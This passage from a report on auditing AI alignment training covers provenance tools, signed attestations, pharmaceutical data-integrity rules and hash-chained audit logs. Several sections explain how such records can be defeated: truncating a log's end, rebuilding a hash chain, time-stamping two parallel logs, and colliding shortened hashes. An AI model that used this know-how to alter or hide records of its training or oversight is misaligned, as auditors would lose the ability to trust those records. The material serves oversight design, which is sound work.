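PROV-ML's structure also fits alignment training poorly. It divides the work into data curation, data preparation and learning, and Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) object in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* that these fixed phases restrict users. In the 2020 description of PROV-ML, a learning process takes in learning data and produces a model, with no obvious place for a model as an input. But in alignment training, one learning process produces a reward model or parent checkpoint,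 and the next takes it as an input.

The same three researchers wrote yProv4ML, a library that saves a PROV graph at the end of a training run. Engineers add calls to their code much as they would for MLflow, a popular open-source tool that collects settings and metrics from training runs. In *yProv4ML* (2025), the researchers report using the library on more than 500 graphics processors in parallel.

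MLflow2PROV builds its graph afterwards, from records that a project already has. According to Ecosyste.ms' *mlflow2prov*, a copy of the tool's documentation, it reads MLflow's records and the project's history in Git, which tracks versions of code. It can replace people's names with pseudonyms, which would help a developer show an auditor who did what without identifying staff. But users have to patch MLflow itself before the tool can read deleted model versions, which would especially interest an auditor.

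DLProv (Pina et al., 2025) records training as it happens and exports a PROV document that can accompany the finished model. Workflow Run RO-Crate covers packaging, which PROV does not. RO-Crate is a format for bundling research files with a machine-readable description of them, and the Workflow Run version adds a workflow's execution history.

| Tool | What the software captures | What people must supply |
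|---|---|---|
| PROV-ML | Actual inputs and outputs at each hook | A specification of every step, and the hooks |
| MLflow2PROV | Whatever Git and MLflow already hold | Good logging in Git and MLflow during the run |
| yProv4ML | Environment variables, required libraries, start and end times | Calls that log settings, metrics, datasets and files, with a mark on each input |
| DLProv | The chosen values, during training | The choice of values and where to capture them; in a version for the Keras library, just a list of switches |
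| Workflow Run RO-Crate | Steps that a workflow manager ran | Anything that happened outside the workflow manager |

None of these tools would record a grader's inputs unless someone asked for them. Pina et al. describe a similar limitation in MLflow2PROV, which has difficulty documenting data preparation that nobody logged in Git or MLflow.

Default settings can also make a record misleading. HPCI-Lab's *yProv4ML* documentation explains that the library treats a logged file as an output unless the engineer marks it as an input, and gives pretrained weights as an example of an input. If an engineer forgot to mark the parent checkpoint, the graph would show it as a product of the run, and an auditor searching for the model's ancestors would miss it. The library also monitors only the main process of a distributed job by default, so calls made by a grader running in another process might not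 be recorded.

### What the tests of DLProv found

Pina et al. trained an image classifier and followed edges in its provenance graph to answer questions an auditor might ask: who trained the model, on what computer, with which settings, and on which data. For instance, they followed `wasGeneratedBy` from the model to the training activity, then `wasAssociatedWith` to the person responsible.

The training data was identified by a file path, `temp_cifar100/train.npz`. That is enough for a colleague working on the same machine, but an auditor would also need the file's hash.

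Recording added little to the run time. Across four tests on small image models, each repeated ten times on two graphics cards, DLProv added 0.5% to 1.4%, while MLflow added 4.3% to 5.8%. Differences this small are hard to measure. In early runs of one test, training without recording took longer than training with DLProv, until the team restricted the job to specific processor cores. The tests also logged only a few numbers per epoch, so they give little indication of how much capturing every grader input would slow a large reinforcement learning run.

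Keeping bulky data outside the graph makes storage easier to manage. Padovani and colleagues reduced the files for one example from 39.8 to 2.7 megabytes by moving the metrics into a compact format and linking to them. A developer could do the same with transcripts and grader inputs.

### Signed statements about files

An auditor can't tell from a PROV graph alone whether somebody has edited it. Software security engineers handle this problem with attestations, which are signed statements that bind a claim to a particular file or run. In-toto, a common attestation format, identifies files by their hashes and attaches a set of claims, called a predicate. Sigstore provides tools for signing these statements and checking the signatures.

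Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose using both for language models. Their paper, from March 2026, lists six groups of training claims that a developer could sign:

| Group | Contents |
|---|---|
| Data | Dataset identifiers, versions or hashes, and sampling policies |
| Code | Training scripts, configuration and code versions |
| Software environment | Lists of exact package versions, and a hash of the system image |
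| Training settings | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, in hashed form |
| Hardware | Type of processor and driver versions, in hashed form |
| Run | Start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, and hashes of the output files |

Before a model enters a trusted environment, a program would check the signed claims and allow, quarantine or block the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run hidden code when loaded. The program quarantines the checkpoint and records what is missing. The four-page position paper includes a plan for testing the idea but has no results yet.

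For an alignment audit, the most useful item is the checksum of the training logs. If a developer signs it when the run ends and hands over the logs a year later, the auditor can confirm that they are the same logs. The hashed settings similarly let a developer keep its learning rate secret and still prove later that it has not changed the value it recorded.

However, none of the six groups mentions graders, reward weights or rater instructions. A developer could put them in the configuration files, but could leave them out and still make every claim on the list.

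Tan and colleagues also address a different threat. They want to protect organisations from malicious or forged files that they get from others, whereas an alignment audit examines the developer who signs the claims. A valid signature shows that the developer made this statement about this file and that nobody has altered the statement since, but it does not show that the statement is true.

Bills of materials have similar strengths and weaknesses. A bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a piece of software, and the two main formats now extend to AI. SPDX 3.0 can describe AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX has a machine-learning version called ML-BOM. Tan and colleagues use CycloneDX 1.6 for claims about a release, including the model's hash, file format, security scan results, an evaluation summary and the permissions the model needs to run.

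An auditor could use such an inventory to find parent models and datasets that a system card does not mention. But the auditor could not tell from a reward model's listing alone whether it graded the training or only monitored it.

### Consistent records can be false

When W3C published the PROV data model, it also published rules for checking PROV records. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) defines a valid record as one that corresponds to a consistent history, and compares this to consistency in logic. A checker would reject a record in which two checkpoints each derive from the other, or in which one name refers to both a dataset and a training run. W3C recommends these checks but does not require them.

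The standards' checks would not catch a lie or an honest mistake. If the raters in the example had actually followed version 5 of the guide, the graph that lists version 4 would still pass. It would also pass if somebody had deleted the line about the monitor, or had never added a line about a second reward model that read the chain of thought.

W3C's PROV standard doesn't require any particular facts about training either. Most timestamps are optional, and a `wasGeneratedBy` statement can omit the activity that produced the model. A developer could comply by recording only that a model was generated on a certain date.

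Somebody therefore has to decide, before the run starts, what a record must contain. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, show how to do this with deliberately simple models. For a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, they required the software to save the training data, the test data, the preparation steps and the fitted line. They recorded these with yProv4ML, then followed the recorded steps in a spreadsheet and got the same line. They note that the required facts may differ from model to model.

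An alignment auditor could borrow this approach, even though a language model can't be rebuilt in a spreadsheet. A profile of PROV, like the one suggested earlier for audit trails, could require the grader records and other alignment facts, and a program could reject any graph that lacked them. The profile could also require a named person to sign a statement that the list of graders is complete. Someone could still leave out a grader, but the signed statement would then be false, and the person who signed it would be accountable.

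None of the papers on these tools and formats reports use by a frontier AI developer. Padovani and colleagues think provenance is underused in machine learning generally because it takes work to set up, can slow training, and may not show developers an immediate benefit. Frontier developers do keep records that serve some of the same purposes. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both worked out, after training, what share of episodes had exposed a model's reasoning to a grader. If they also exported those records as PROV graphs with an agreed alignment profile, an outside auditor could run the same queries at both companies without first learning each one's internal systems.

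## What do pharmaceutical data-integrity rules add?

A provenance graph can be consistent and still omit important facts. Drug regulators have long dealt with such records. A drug maker tests samples from each batch before selling it, and loses money when a batch fails. Its laboratory can issue a certificate that omits failed tests, even though every number on it is genuine. Regulators therefore ask for the raw records as well as the results.

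The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls one form of this "testing into compliance". The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) describes it as testing different samples until one gives the result the laboratory wants. (CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice.) Some laboratories disguised the extra tests by running real samples during supposed equipment checks.

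Retesting can get a bad batch approved because measurements are noisy. If a bad batch has a 20% chance of passing any single test, the chance that it passes at least one of ten independent tests is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. An inspector who sees only the pass can't tell this batch from one that passed its first test. An AI developer could do the same with an honesty evaluation by running it on ten neighbouring checkpoints and reporting only the best score.

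### The Able Laboratories case

Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, recalled all its products in May 2005. In July, FDA investigators reported that analysts and supervisors there had replaced failing results with passing ones by substituting vials, changing the recorded weights of samples, and altering how the software processed the measurements. They had also cut and pasted chromatograms, the charts used to measure how much of each substance a sample contains.

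The company's quality unit, which was supposed to check the laboratory's work, had released batches without reviewing the electronic data or the audit trails. An inspector who read only the reported results would have seen passes and missed the failures in the electronic files.

Brennan (2018), in *Data Integrity*, reports that US and British inspectors had frequently cited problems like Able's, including attempts to discard or re-enter data on computer systems. The FDA now expects a company to keep every result, including obvious errors and failures. If a laboratory has a sound scientific reason to exclude a result, the batch record must still contain the original figure and the investigation that justified doing so.

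Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if its manufacture did not follow good manufacturing practice. A company can therefore break the law by making or documenting a batch improperly, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets.

### What the official texts require

The binding US rule on electronic records is Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its main list of controls, *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* (eCFR), applies where the people responsible for the records also control access to the system. Paragraph (e) requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when operators create, modify or delete a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA copy it.

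The FDA's 2018 document explains how the agency interprets its rules and is not itself binding. In the same year, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions*, which covers laboratory studies, clinical trials, manufacturing, distribution and drug safety monitoring. GXP is the collective name for the rules in these fields, and the X stands for any one of them. The MHRA asks companies to judge how much a piece of data influences decisions and how easily someone could delete, amend or exclude it unnoticed, then put the most effort into data that rates high on both.

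The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates coordinate their standards, has its own guidance, PI 041. PIC/S wrote it mainly for inspectors, and it took effect on 1 July 2021 (PIC/S, 2021).

The EU text is weaker than the American one on audit trails. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which interprets the EU's manufacturing rules for computer systems, says only that companies should consider building in an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. But it goes further than paragraph (e) in saying that companies should document the reason for changing or deleting relevant data.

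The July 2025 draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11* is much stricter. It would require software to log every manual interaction automatically, recording the user, the old and new values and the time, and to prompt the user for a reason. Nobody could edit the audit trail, and switching it off would create an entry.

The revision is not yet in force, so the 2011 version of Annex 11 applies for now. The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on the revision and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence from July to October 2025. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described both as works in progress. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had hoped to finish Annex 22 by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027.

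### ALCOA+ for an alignment run

All these texts share a set of attributes that good records should have. The first five form the acronym ALCOA, and the plus sign in ALCOA+ stands for the last four. MHRA expects the same of companies whichever acronym they use. The table's third and fourth columns apply each attribute to alignment training.

| Attribute | In a laboratory | In an alignment run | A breach |
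|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who did the work | Every change to a reward, grader or dataset names a person, or a program and the person responsible for it | Someone edits the reward function from a shared account |
| Legible | Other people can read and understand the entry, and it is permanent | Logged numbers come with their formulas and versions, and stored tokens with the tokenizer that decodes them | A column called "aux_3" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and nobody remembers what it measured |
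| Contemporaneous | Staff record each action as they perform it | The software saves grader inputs, scores and changes at each step | An engineer reconstructs the reward weights from memory for the system card |
| Original | The laboratory keeps the first capture or a true copy | The developer keeps the raw grader inputs and scores | The team saves a picture of the reward curve and deletes the scores |
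| Accurate | The entry matches what happened | Logged settings come from the running code | The log repeats the settings file, although a later command changed the KL penalty |
| Complete | Failed, aborted and repeated tests stay in the record | Crashed runs, dropped episodes and failed evaluations stay in the record | Staff delete a failed honesty test after a second attempt passes |
| Consistent | Dates, sequences and totals agree | Times, step numbers and identifiers agree across systems | An evaluation report is older than the checkpoint it describes |
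| Enduring | Records last for the whole retention period | Records last as long as the model or any of its descendants is in use | A storage policy deletes grader inputs after 90 days |
| Available | Inspectors can readily read and copy the records | An auditor can search and export them | The transcripts sit in an archive that no current software can open |

It is harder to establish who did what on a training cluster than at a laboratory bench. The FDA objects to shared logins because they make it impossible to tell who acted, although it accepts shared read-only accounts. Training jobs may run under a team's shared service account, so the log also has to record who submitted each job. An AI agent that adjusts settings during a run, like the one in *Interactive Training 2*, needs its own account and a named person responsible for its actions.

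Legibility depends partly on context. The FDA points out that the number 23 means nothing without a unit such as milligrams. A KL divergence is just as hard to interpret without its reference model.

The FDA distinguishes static records from dynamic ones when it explains what counts as an original record. An infrared spectrometer, which identifies substances by the light they absorb, produces a dynamic record, a file that an analyst can reprocess. A printout of the same measurement is static, and it may leave out a contaminant if it doesn't show the full spectrum, so the company has to keep the file. An average reward is like the printout because it can leave out details that the individual scores contain.

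The timing rule affects the choice of software. The FDA expects a laboratory to save chromatography data permanently after each sample injection, including aborted ones, rather than only at the end of the set. (Instruments that can't keep an electronic trail need other controls, such as notebooks with numbered pages.) A training library that writes its record only when a run ends would not meet this standard, and a crash could destroy the record of a run that an auditor wants to examine.

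None of the nine attributes concerns whether the recorded work was good. MHRA makes this point about laboratory data, and it applies equally to AI training, where a developer could keep a flawless record of a reward function that trained the model to flatter people.

### Reading the audit trail before release

Drug companies have to review audit trails even when everything looks fine, whereas engineers tend to open training logs when something looks wrong. The FDA compares this review to checking the crossings-out on a paper record. The person who reviews a record reads its audit trail at the same time, and where regulations require a review before a batch is sold, that review includes the audit trail.

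The draft Annex 11 would require that the reviewer not be directly involved in the work. PIC/S acknowledges that reading every entry may not be effective and asks reviewers to concentrate on the riskiest ones. Reviewers would look for repeated activities, errors, omissions and unauthorised departures from the process, and verify the reason for each change. The person who certifies the batch would have access to the findings when deciding.

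A developer could copy this almost unchanged. Before a release, someone outside the training team would review every change to a grader, reward weight, data filter or environment, and every evaluation that staff ran more than once. Most learning-rate changes would need only a glance, but giving a grader access to a new field would need a proper explanation.

A reviewer who reads only the changes logged in an audit trail will miss a fault that was there from the start. For example, if a grader could read the chain of thought from the first step of a run, the audit trail would contain no entry about it. The reviewer also has to read samples of the underlying record, such as the exact grader inputs that Redwood Research recommends checking.

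Reviewers who read samples one at a time can miss patterns across them. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate how serious manufacturing problems were. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. But when Bhandari and the client sorted the ratings by site, they found that one site had never received a "high". The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It gave lower ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing.

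Graders could fail in the same way. A reward model's scores might look sensible for every answer a reviewer reads, yet average half a point lower for answers in one language. The reviewer needs to see the scores grouped by language, task and grader version, as well as individual transcripts.

### Keeping deletion rights away from the people being checked

The FDA recommends that system administrators, who can alter files and settings, be independent of the people responsible for the records' content. The draft Annex 11 would make this a general principle. People who do the regulated work would have no administrator privileges, and only an administrator not involved in that work could turn off the audit trail.

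In machine learning, the researcher who launches a run can often also delete its logs. They may have a stake in the result, but routine cleanup can also delete evidence.

Other industries have the same problem with ordinary business data. Khan (2026) observes in *Proof-Gated Publication* that the evidence an auditor needs often sits in the same account that produced the error. Khan proposes splitting the work between three accounts: a producer that writes the data, a steward that holds proofs the producer can't delete alone, and a publisher that makes the data visible to users. The software publishes a table only if a cryptographic fingerprint of its rows matches what the job declared it would write. In a benchmark on tables of up to one million rows, it caught all 8,000 faults Khan planted.

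Applied to training, this design would stop a half-written transcript file from passing as complete. It would not detect a bad declaration. If the team declared that a grader should receive the chain of thought, and the grader received it, the fingerprints would match.

A simpler version might be enough for many developers. Researchers could add to the logs but not change or delete anything, and an infrastructure team with no role in training the model would hold the deletion rights. Very small teams may not have enough people for this. PIC/S's draft annex on AI, *Annex 22*, has a workaround for a similar problem. If an organisation can't keep the people who have seen the test data apart from those who train the model, anyone who might have seen the data may work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

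This independence is limited because the administrator works for the same company as the researchers and may own shares whose value depends on the launch. Separating their duties makes it much harder for one person to lose or alter evidence, but it offers little protection against a decision by senior management.

### Testing the recorder itself

Part 11 requires companies to validate their record-keeping systems, which means showing with evidence that the systems do the job their users rely on them to do. Validation must cover accuracy, reliability, consistent performance and "the ability to discern invalid or altered records" (eCFR).

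Buying reputable software is not enough. In an example from the FDA, a company can show that a platform for generating production instructions works as specified and still not know whether a particular set of instructions contains the right calculations. Similarly, an experiment tracker may store everything it receives but record nothing from the graders because nobody connected it to them. Alstrup (2024), a Danish medicines inspector, compares electronic documents from a system without a validated audit trail to notes written in pencil by someone who knows they can be erased.

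A developer could validate its training recorder by planting faults before a run begins:

- Change a reward weight, then check that the log contains the old value, the new value and the right name.
- Put a distinctive sentence in a chain of thought, send it to a test grader, and check that the exposure query finds it.
- Stop one of the grader processes in the middle of a step, and check that the missing scores are visible as a gap.
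- Try to delete an entry from a researcher's account.

The second test would be particularly useful because it would also expose a recorder that can miss graders running in other processes, as yProv4ML can on its default settings.

The main objection is the cost of revalidation. Under the draft Annex 11, companies would have to revalidate a system after any significant change that might affect data integrity. Yan (2026) argues in *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* that in regulated settings, the cost of revalidating changed code often exceeds the perceived benefit of changing it. Yan therefore built a layer around a library of 558 reporting components so that companies could connect the library to AI tools without changing its code.

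A developer that edits its training code every day could not complete weeks of paperwork for each edit. But it could run planted-fault tests automatically whenever a job starts, as software teams already do with other tests. The results would also guard against people trusting a system because it was once validated and no longer checking what it records, a danger that MHRA warns about.

### How far the comparison holds

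A drug manufacturer follows the same approved instructions for every batch and checks the product against a specification, which lists the tests and acceptable results. It investigates any result outside those limits. In alignment training, by contrast, staff change the data and rewards as they learn what works. Nobody has an agreed specification for an aligned model, so an auditor can't ask to see every "out-of-specification" model.

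But the rules also cover work that looks more like research, such as laboratory safety studies and clinical trials, which fall under GXP. Each study or trial is done once, and its outcome is uncertain. Staff write a plan and record any departures from it. A training run is more like such a study than like the manufacture of a batch of tablets. MHRA considers data to be at greater risk when a process is complex and inconsistent and its outcome is open-ended and subjective. On that view, the records of exploratory work need closer attention than those of routine work.

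A developer can also write a specification for a particular claim. For "No active grader received reasoning text in any episode", the limit is zero exposed episodes, and even one is a failure that somebody must investigate. "Every training file passed the filter for biological risks" can be specified the same way. Claims such as "the model is honest" remain hard to specify.

The draft Annex 22 offers useful controls for claims that depend on evaluations. PIC/S would have companies approve the acceptance criteria before testing begins, justify any test data they leave out, and record when and how many times they used each dataset. The count would show whether a developer had run its honesty evaluation ten times and reported only one score.

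The same draft can be used to argue against applying ALCOA+ to training. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* says Annex 22 sets requirements for the selection, training and validation of models, but the draft has four sections on acceptance criteria and testing and none on recording the training run. The inspectors who developed data-integrity rules for laboratories apparently thought good tests mattered more than training records for AI models in drug factories.

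Draft Annex 22 relies on tests alone for a reason that doesn't apply to chatbots and coding agents. It covers only models that stay fixed after training, always give the same output for the same input, and perform a task that experts have described in detail, so testers can sample the task's inputs fairly thoroughly. The draft would bar large language models from any use with a direct effect on patients, product quality or data integrity. EMA is now reconsidering this exclusion and held a workshop on it in June and July 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. If the final version admits language models, the drafters will have to decide whether tests alone are still enough.

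Enforcement is where the comparison is weakest. FDA inspectors can examine and copy every record that the manufacturing rules require, including an email that authorises the release of a batch. An AI developer that adopts ALCOA+ voluntarily can keep excellent records and refuse to show them to anyone. Even legal powers have not solved the problem for drugs. In 2018, more than two decades after it issued Part 11, the FDA was reporting that its inspectors had increasingly found violations involving data integrity. (Some of that increase may reflect inspectors looking more closely.)

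Heavy rules can also lead people to avoid recording their work. If a researcher needs three approvals to try a new reward, the quickest way to test the idea is to run it where nothing is recorded. MHRA advises companies to keep official records close to where the work happens, so that staff don't write results down informally and copy them out later. For training, this means the software should do nearly all the recording, and people should have to enter little more than a reason when they change something important.

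The strongest case is for borrowing the rules on attribution, original records, deletion rights and independent review, because they don't depend on a fixed process and they deal with both honest mistakes and deliberate concealment. Requiring prior approval for every change suits a tablet factory much better than a research team. MHRA does not expect companies to run routine forensic checks on their data, and wants their effort to match the risk.

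Developers don't always know in advance which experiment will matter. A run started to test an idea may produce the checkpoint that becomes the next release. Automatic recording has to be on from the start of every run, because nobody can create a contemporaneous record afterwards. Human review can wait until someone proposes to build a release on the checkpoint or to use its outputs as training data. If the reviewer then finds gaps in the records, they can ask the team to repeat the run or refuse to approve any claim that depends on the missing part.

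## How can reliable records be kept without external tracking tools?

Many developers would automate record-keeping with a hosted experiment tracker such as Weights & Biases, which receives settings and metrics over the internet during a run. Some sites can't use one. A company may cut its cluster off from the internet to prevent theft of its model weights, and the compute nodes on many supercomputers have no outbound connection. A hospital's contracts or a government's secrecy rules may forbid sending data to an outside service. A drug company would have to validate the tracker before relying on it.

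Some frontier training now runs without live internet access. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that these models use a stored copy of the web, though OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. (This limits what the models can reach, and need not stop engineers from using a hosted tracker.)

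### Trackers in offline mode

The easiest solution is to keep a familiar tracker and turn off its connection. In offline mode, Weights & Biases writes each run to a local folder, which an engineer can upload later from a connected machine. MLflow can write to local files, a local database or a server on the site's own network. TensorBoard, a program for plotting training curves, reads files that the training code saves to disk. HPCI-Lab's yProv4ML stores its records in PROV-JSON, a text format for provenance graphs.

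These modes work without a connection, but they leave the records easy to alter. When MLflow stores its records as files, each metric is a text file with a time, a value and a step on every line. Anyone who can write to the folder can change a reward of 0.31 to 0.61 in a text editor, and MLflow will plot the new number. TensorBoard's files include checksums to guard against disk errors, but someone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum.

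With a hosted service, logged values normally reach a computer outside the team's control within seconds. In offline mode, they may stay on the team's disks for weeks before anyone uploads them, and an auditor can't tell from the uploaded copy whether someone changed them in the meantime.

### A log made of ordinary files

The audit-trail library from Ojewale and colleagues is a proof of concept that needs no server. It keeps the trail in a text file called `audit_trail.jsonl`, with one event per line. An engineer attaches a short callback to a script that uses Hugging Face's Trainer, a common training program. The library then records each technical event, such as a saved checkpoint. Staff add approvals and waivers to the same file from the command line. Other training code can call the library's general logger, which a developer could use to record events for graders and rewards.

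In a large run, each machine should write its own file. If a thousand machines shared one file, two of them could read the same latest entry and each write a successor to it, which would split the record in two. A coordinating program should regularly copy the latest hash from every file into a main log. If a machine's file later goes missing, the main log will still contain the hashes copied from it.

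Transcripts and grader inputs belong in separate files, with their hashes in the log. A log with one 500-byte event for each of ten million episodes would then take up only 5 gigabytes.

Alnasir advises researchers to use each node's own disk for temporary files and to keep provenance records on persistent storage. Many clusters wipe a node's disk when a job ends, which would delete any log left there. Alnasir also recommends recording the node type, the library versions and the identifier of the container image, which is a packaged copy of the software environment. An auditor of an isolated site will probably need the image itself, because its packages may come from an internal server that outsiders can't reach.

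At regular intervals, a separate program should sign the latest hash with a private key. The infrastructure staff who hold the deletion rights should also hold this key, on a device that the training team can't read. Otherwise, anyone who can edit the log can also sign the edited version.

When an auditor asks for the records, staff put the logs, the files they refer to, the signatures and the public keys on an approved drive. They add a manifest that lists every file with its hash, and can use the RO-Crate format for this. Security officers then check what is leaving the site. If they withhold a file, its hash stays in the log, so the auditor knows the file existed and can recognise it if someone produces it later. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording each export as another event in the log, to show who inspected which evidence and when. Their library does not encrypt the log, so the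 site should encrypt the drive.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Each event in the library's file includes the hash of the event before it (`prev_hash`) and a hash of its own (`curr_hash`). The library uses SHA-256, a standard hash function whose output is usually written as 64 characters:

curr_hash = SHA-256(event contents + prev_hash)

The first event has no predecessor, so its `prev_hash` is the fixed word GENESIS. The invented chain below omits most fields and shortens the hashes to four characters.

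```
{"n":1, "event_type":"FineTuneStart",   "details":"run rl-07",
 "prev_hash":"GENESIS", "curr_hash":"4b7e"}

{"n":2, "event_type":"GraderChanged",   "details":"v12 reads answer and reasoning",
 "prev_hash":"4b7e",    "curr_hash":"c91a"}

{"n":3, "event_type":"CheckpointSaved", "details":"step 500",
 "prev_hash":"c91a",    "curr_hash":"07d3"}
```

Suppose an engineer wants to hide that version 12 of a grader received the model's reasoning, and deletes the words "and reasoning" from event 2. An auditor then runs the library's `verify_log` function, which recalculates the hashes in order. The hash of event 2 is now e25f instead of c91a, so the function reports a mismatch there. If the engineer also changes the stored hash to e25f, event 2 passes, but event 3 still lists c91a as the hash of event 2. To hide the edit, the engineer has to recalculate the hash of every later event as well.

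This check works only if the text is identical byte for byte. A program that saves the same event with its fields in a different order, or writes 0.10 as 0.1, will get a different hash even though nobody has tampered with the record. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in a similar log by fixing the order of the fields and rounding the model's weights to eight decimal places before hashing. Because of the rounding, the hash can miss very small changes to the weights, which hashing the exact bytes of the checkpoint file would catch.

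The log from Xu, Luo and colleagues contains more of what an alignment auditor would want. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, it records the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the validation metrics and a hash of the new weights. An auditor can replay the chain and confirm that the last weight hash matches the model in question. However, the dataset's fingerprint is calculated from the documents' identifiers, so someone could rewrite document 417, keep its number and leave the fingerprint unchanged. A developer can close this gap by using a hash of each document as its identifier. The researchers also note that a valid log does not prove that the training computation ran correctly.

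The dataset fingerprint uses a Merkle tree. A program hashes every item, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one hash remains. To prove that an item was in the set, the developer reveals that item and one hash for each level of the tree. For the 2.9 million grader scores from one stage of Apertus 8B's training, each proof would need 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, and the developer would not have to reveal any other scores.

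### What a chain does not stop

Someone who controls the file can still defeat the chain in several ways. The last column of the table applies if an outsider already holds the final hash, 07d3, and knows that the log had three events.

| Change to the log | Chain alone | Chain plus the outsider's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Edit event 2 | Mismatch at event 2 | Caught |
| Delete event 2 | Mismatch at event 3 | Caught |
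| Delete event 3 | No mismatch | Caught |
| Edit event 2 and recalculate events 2 and 3 | No mismatch | Caught |
| Never record the grader change | No mismatch | Not caught |

Deleting the end works because the first two events of a valid chain are also a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system, acknowledges that the system's log has this weakness, because without outside information a log with a missing end looks the same as one that was always shorter. Security researchers call deleting the end of a log a truncation attack. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the trail, but the auditor also needs to know how long the trail should be.

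Cutting entries off the end of a released model's log is harder because the log must still include a checkpoint whose hash matches the model. But someone can delete anything recorded after that checkpoint without being detected, including a failed honesty test or a reviewer's objection to the release.

An ordinary computer can rebuild the hash chain for a 5-gigabyte log in about a minute. A signature stops an engineer who doesn't have the signing key from passing off a rebuilt chain as the original, but the organisation that holds the key can sign a new version at any time.

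Changing the secret key after each round helps protect a log against intruders. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes Nitro, which derives each entry's tag from earlier entries and changing keys. If the system erases its old keys, an intruder who breaks in on day 10 can't forge entries from the first nine days. But a developer that kept a copy of the starting key and state could regenerate the whole log.

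This matters because the developer is the party being audited. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service. Customers can check the integrity of CloudTrail's logs if they trust Amazon, but that assumption fails when Amazon is a party to the dispute.

### Sending a few bytes outside

Developers can make later tampering with the log detectable by giving its latest hash and the number of events to someone they don't control, before anyone has a reason to change the log. Both fit on an index card, so even a site with no network connection can do this.

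The less often the developer lodges a hash of the records, the more history someone could rewrite. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, suggests lodging a hash after every privileged action in high-risk settings and once per mission in a low-risk simulator. For a training run, a reasonable schedule would be once a day and immediately after any change to a grader or reward. If staff lodge a hash at nine each evening and discover a faulty grader at three in the afternoon, they have six hours to rewrite that day's record. An auditor can reduce the temptation by sometimes asking for the hash at an unannounced time.

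Someone can print the 64 characters of the log's hash and post them to the auditor, or read them out over the telephone. Dictation is easier with an agreed list of 2,048 ordinary words, because 24 of them can encode the whole hash. Reading out only the first 16 characters is unsafe, because a dishonest developer can prepare many versions of an honest log and a false log and look for one of each whose short hashes match. This takes roughly 2³², or about four billion, attempts, which is trivial for a company with a training cluster. Matching the full hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible.

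Nobody can reconstruct a log from its hash, but someone could test guesses against the hash of a short, predictable entry. Adding a random number to the entry before hashing it, as Xu, Luo and colleagues do for model weights, prevents this. Someone who replaced a daily hash with stolen data could send out only 32 bytes a day, or about 12 kilobytes a year, far too little to smuggle out a model's weights.

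A law firm or an audit firm can act as an escrow holder and keep the hashes in a dated register. An auditor can use the hashes to detect a false log, but not to recover a missing one. For important runs, the holder could also store an encrypted copy of the records on drives, while a different party keeps the decryption key. The auditor could then recover the records after a fire or a deliberate deletion.

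RFC 3161, an internet standard, describes how a trusted time-stamping authority can certify that a hash existed at a certain time. The developer sends the authority only a hash of the log, not the log itself, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. Staff at an isolated site can take the request off-site on approved media and bring the token back. OpenSSL, which is already installed on most Linux systems, can create the request and check the token.

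*Agent Flight Recorder* notes that this time-stamping method depends on a designated authority. A time-stamp also does not show that only one version of a log existed. A developer could maintain two logs, one with the grader change and one without, and have both stamped every day. It could later show the auditor only the log without the change, with an authentic token for each day. An escrow holder who accepts only one hash per run per day would prevent this. A transparency log, which is a public append-only list, would also prevent it if each entry named its run, because the auditor could see both entries.

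A resident inspector, an outsider who works at the site, can copy down the hash in person. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026. They will be able to read many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, but OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests and can ask for redactions of non-public information before publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month placement for six evaluators, who will assess models during and after training.

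Neither announcement mentions collecting log hashes. Collecting them would add perhaps five minutes a day to an evaluator's work, though the contract would have to allow the evaluator to take the hashes off-site. An inspector could also watch the signing program run and choose when to deposit a hash, which a remote escrow holder can't do.

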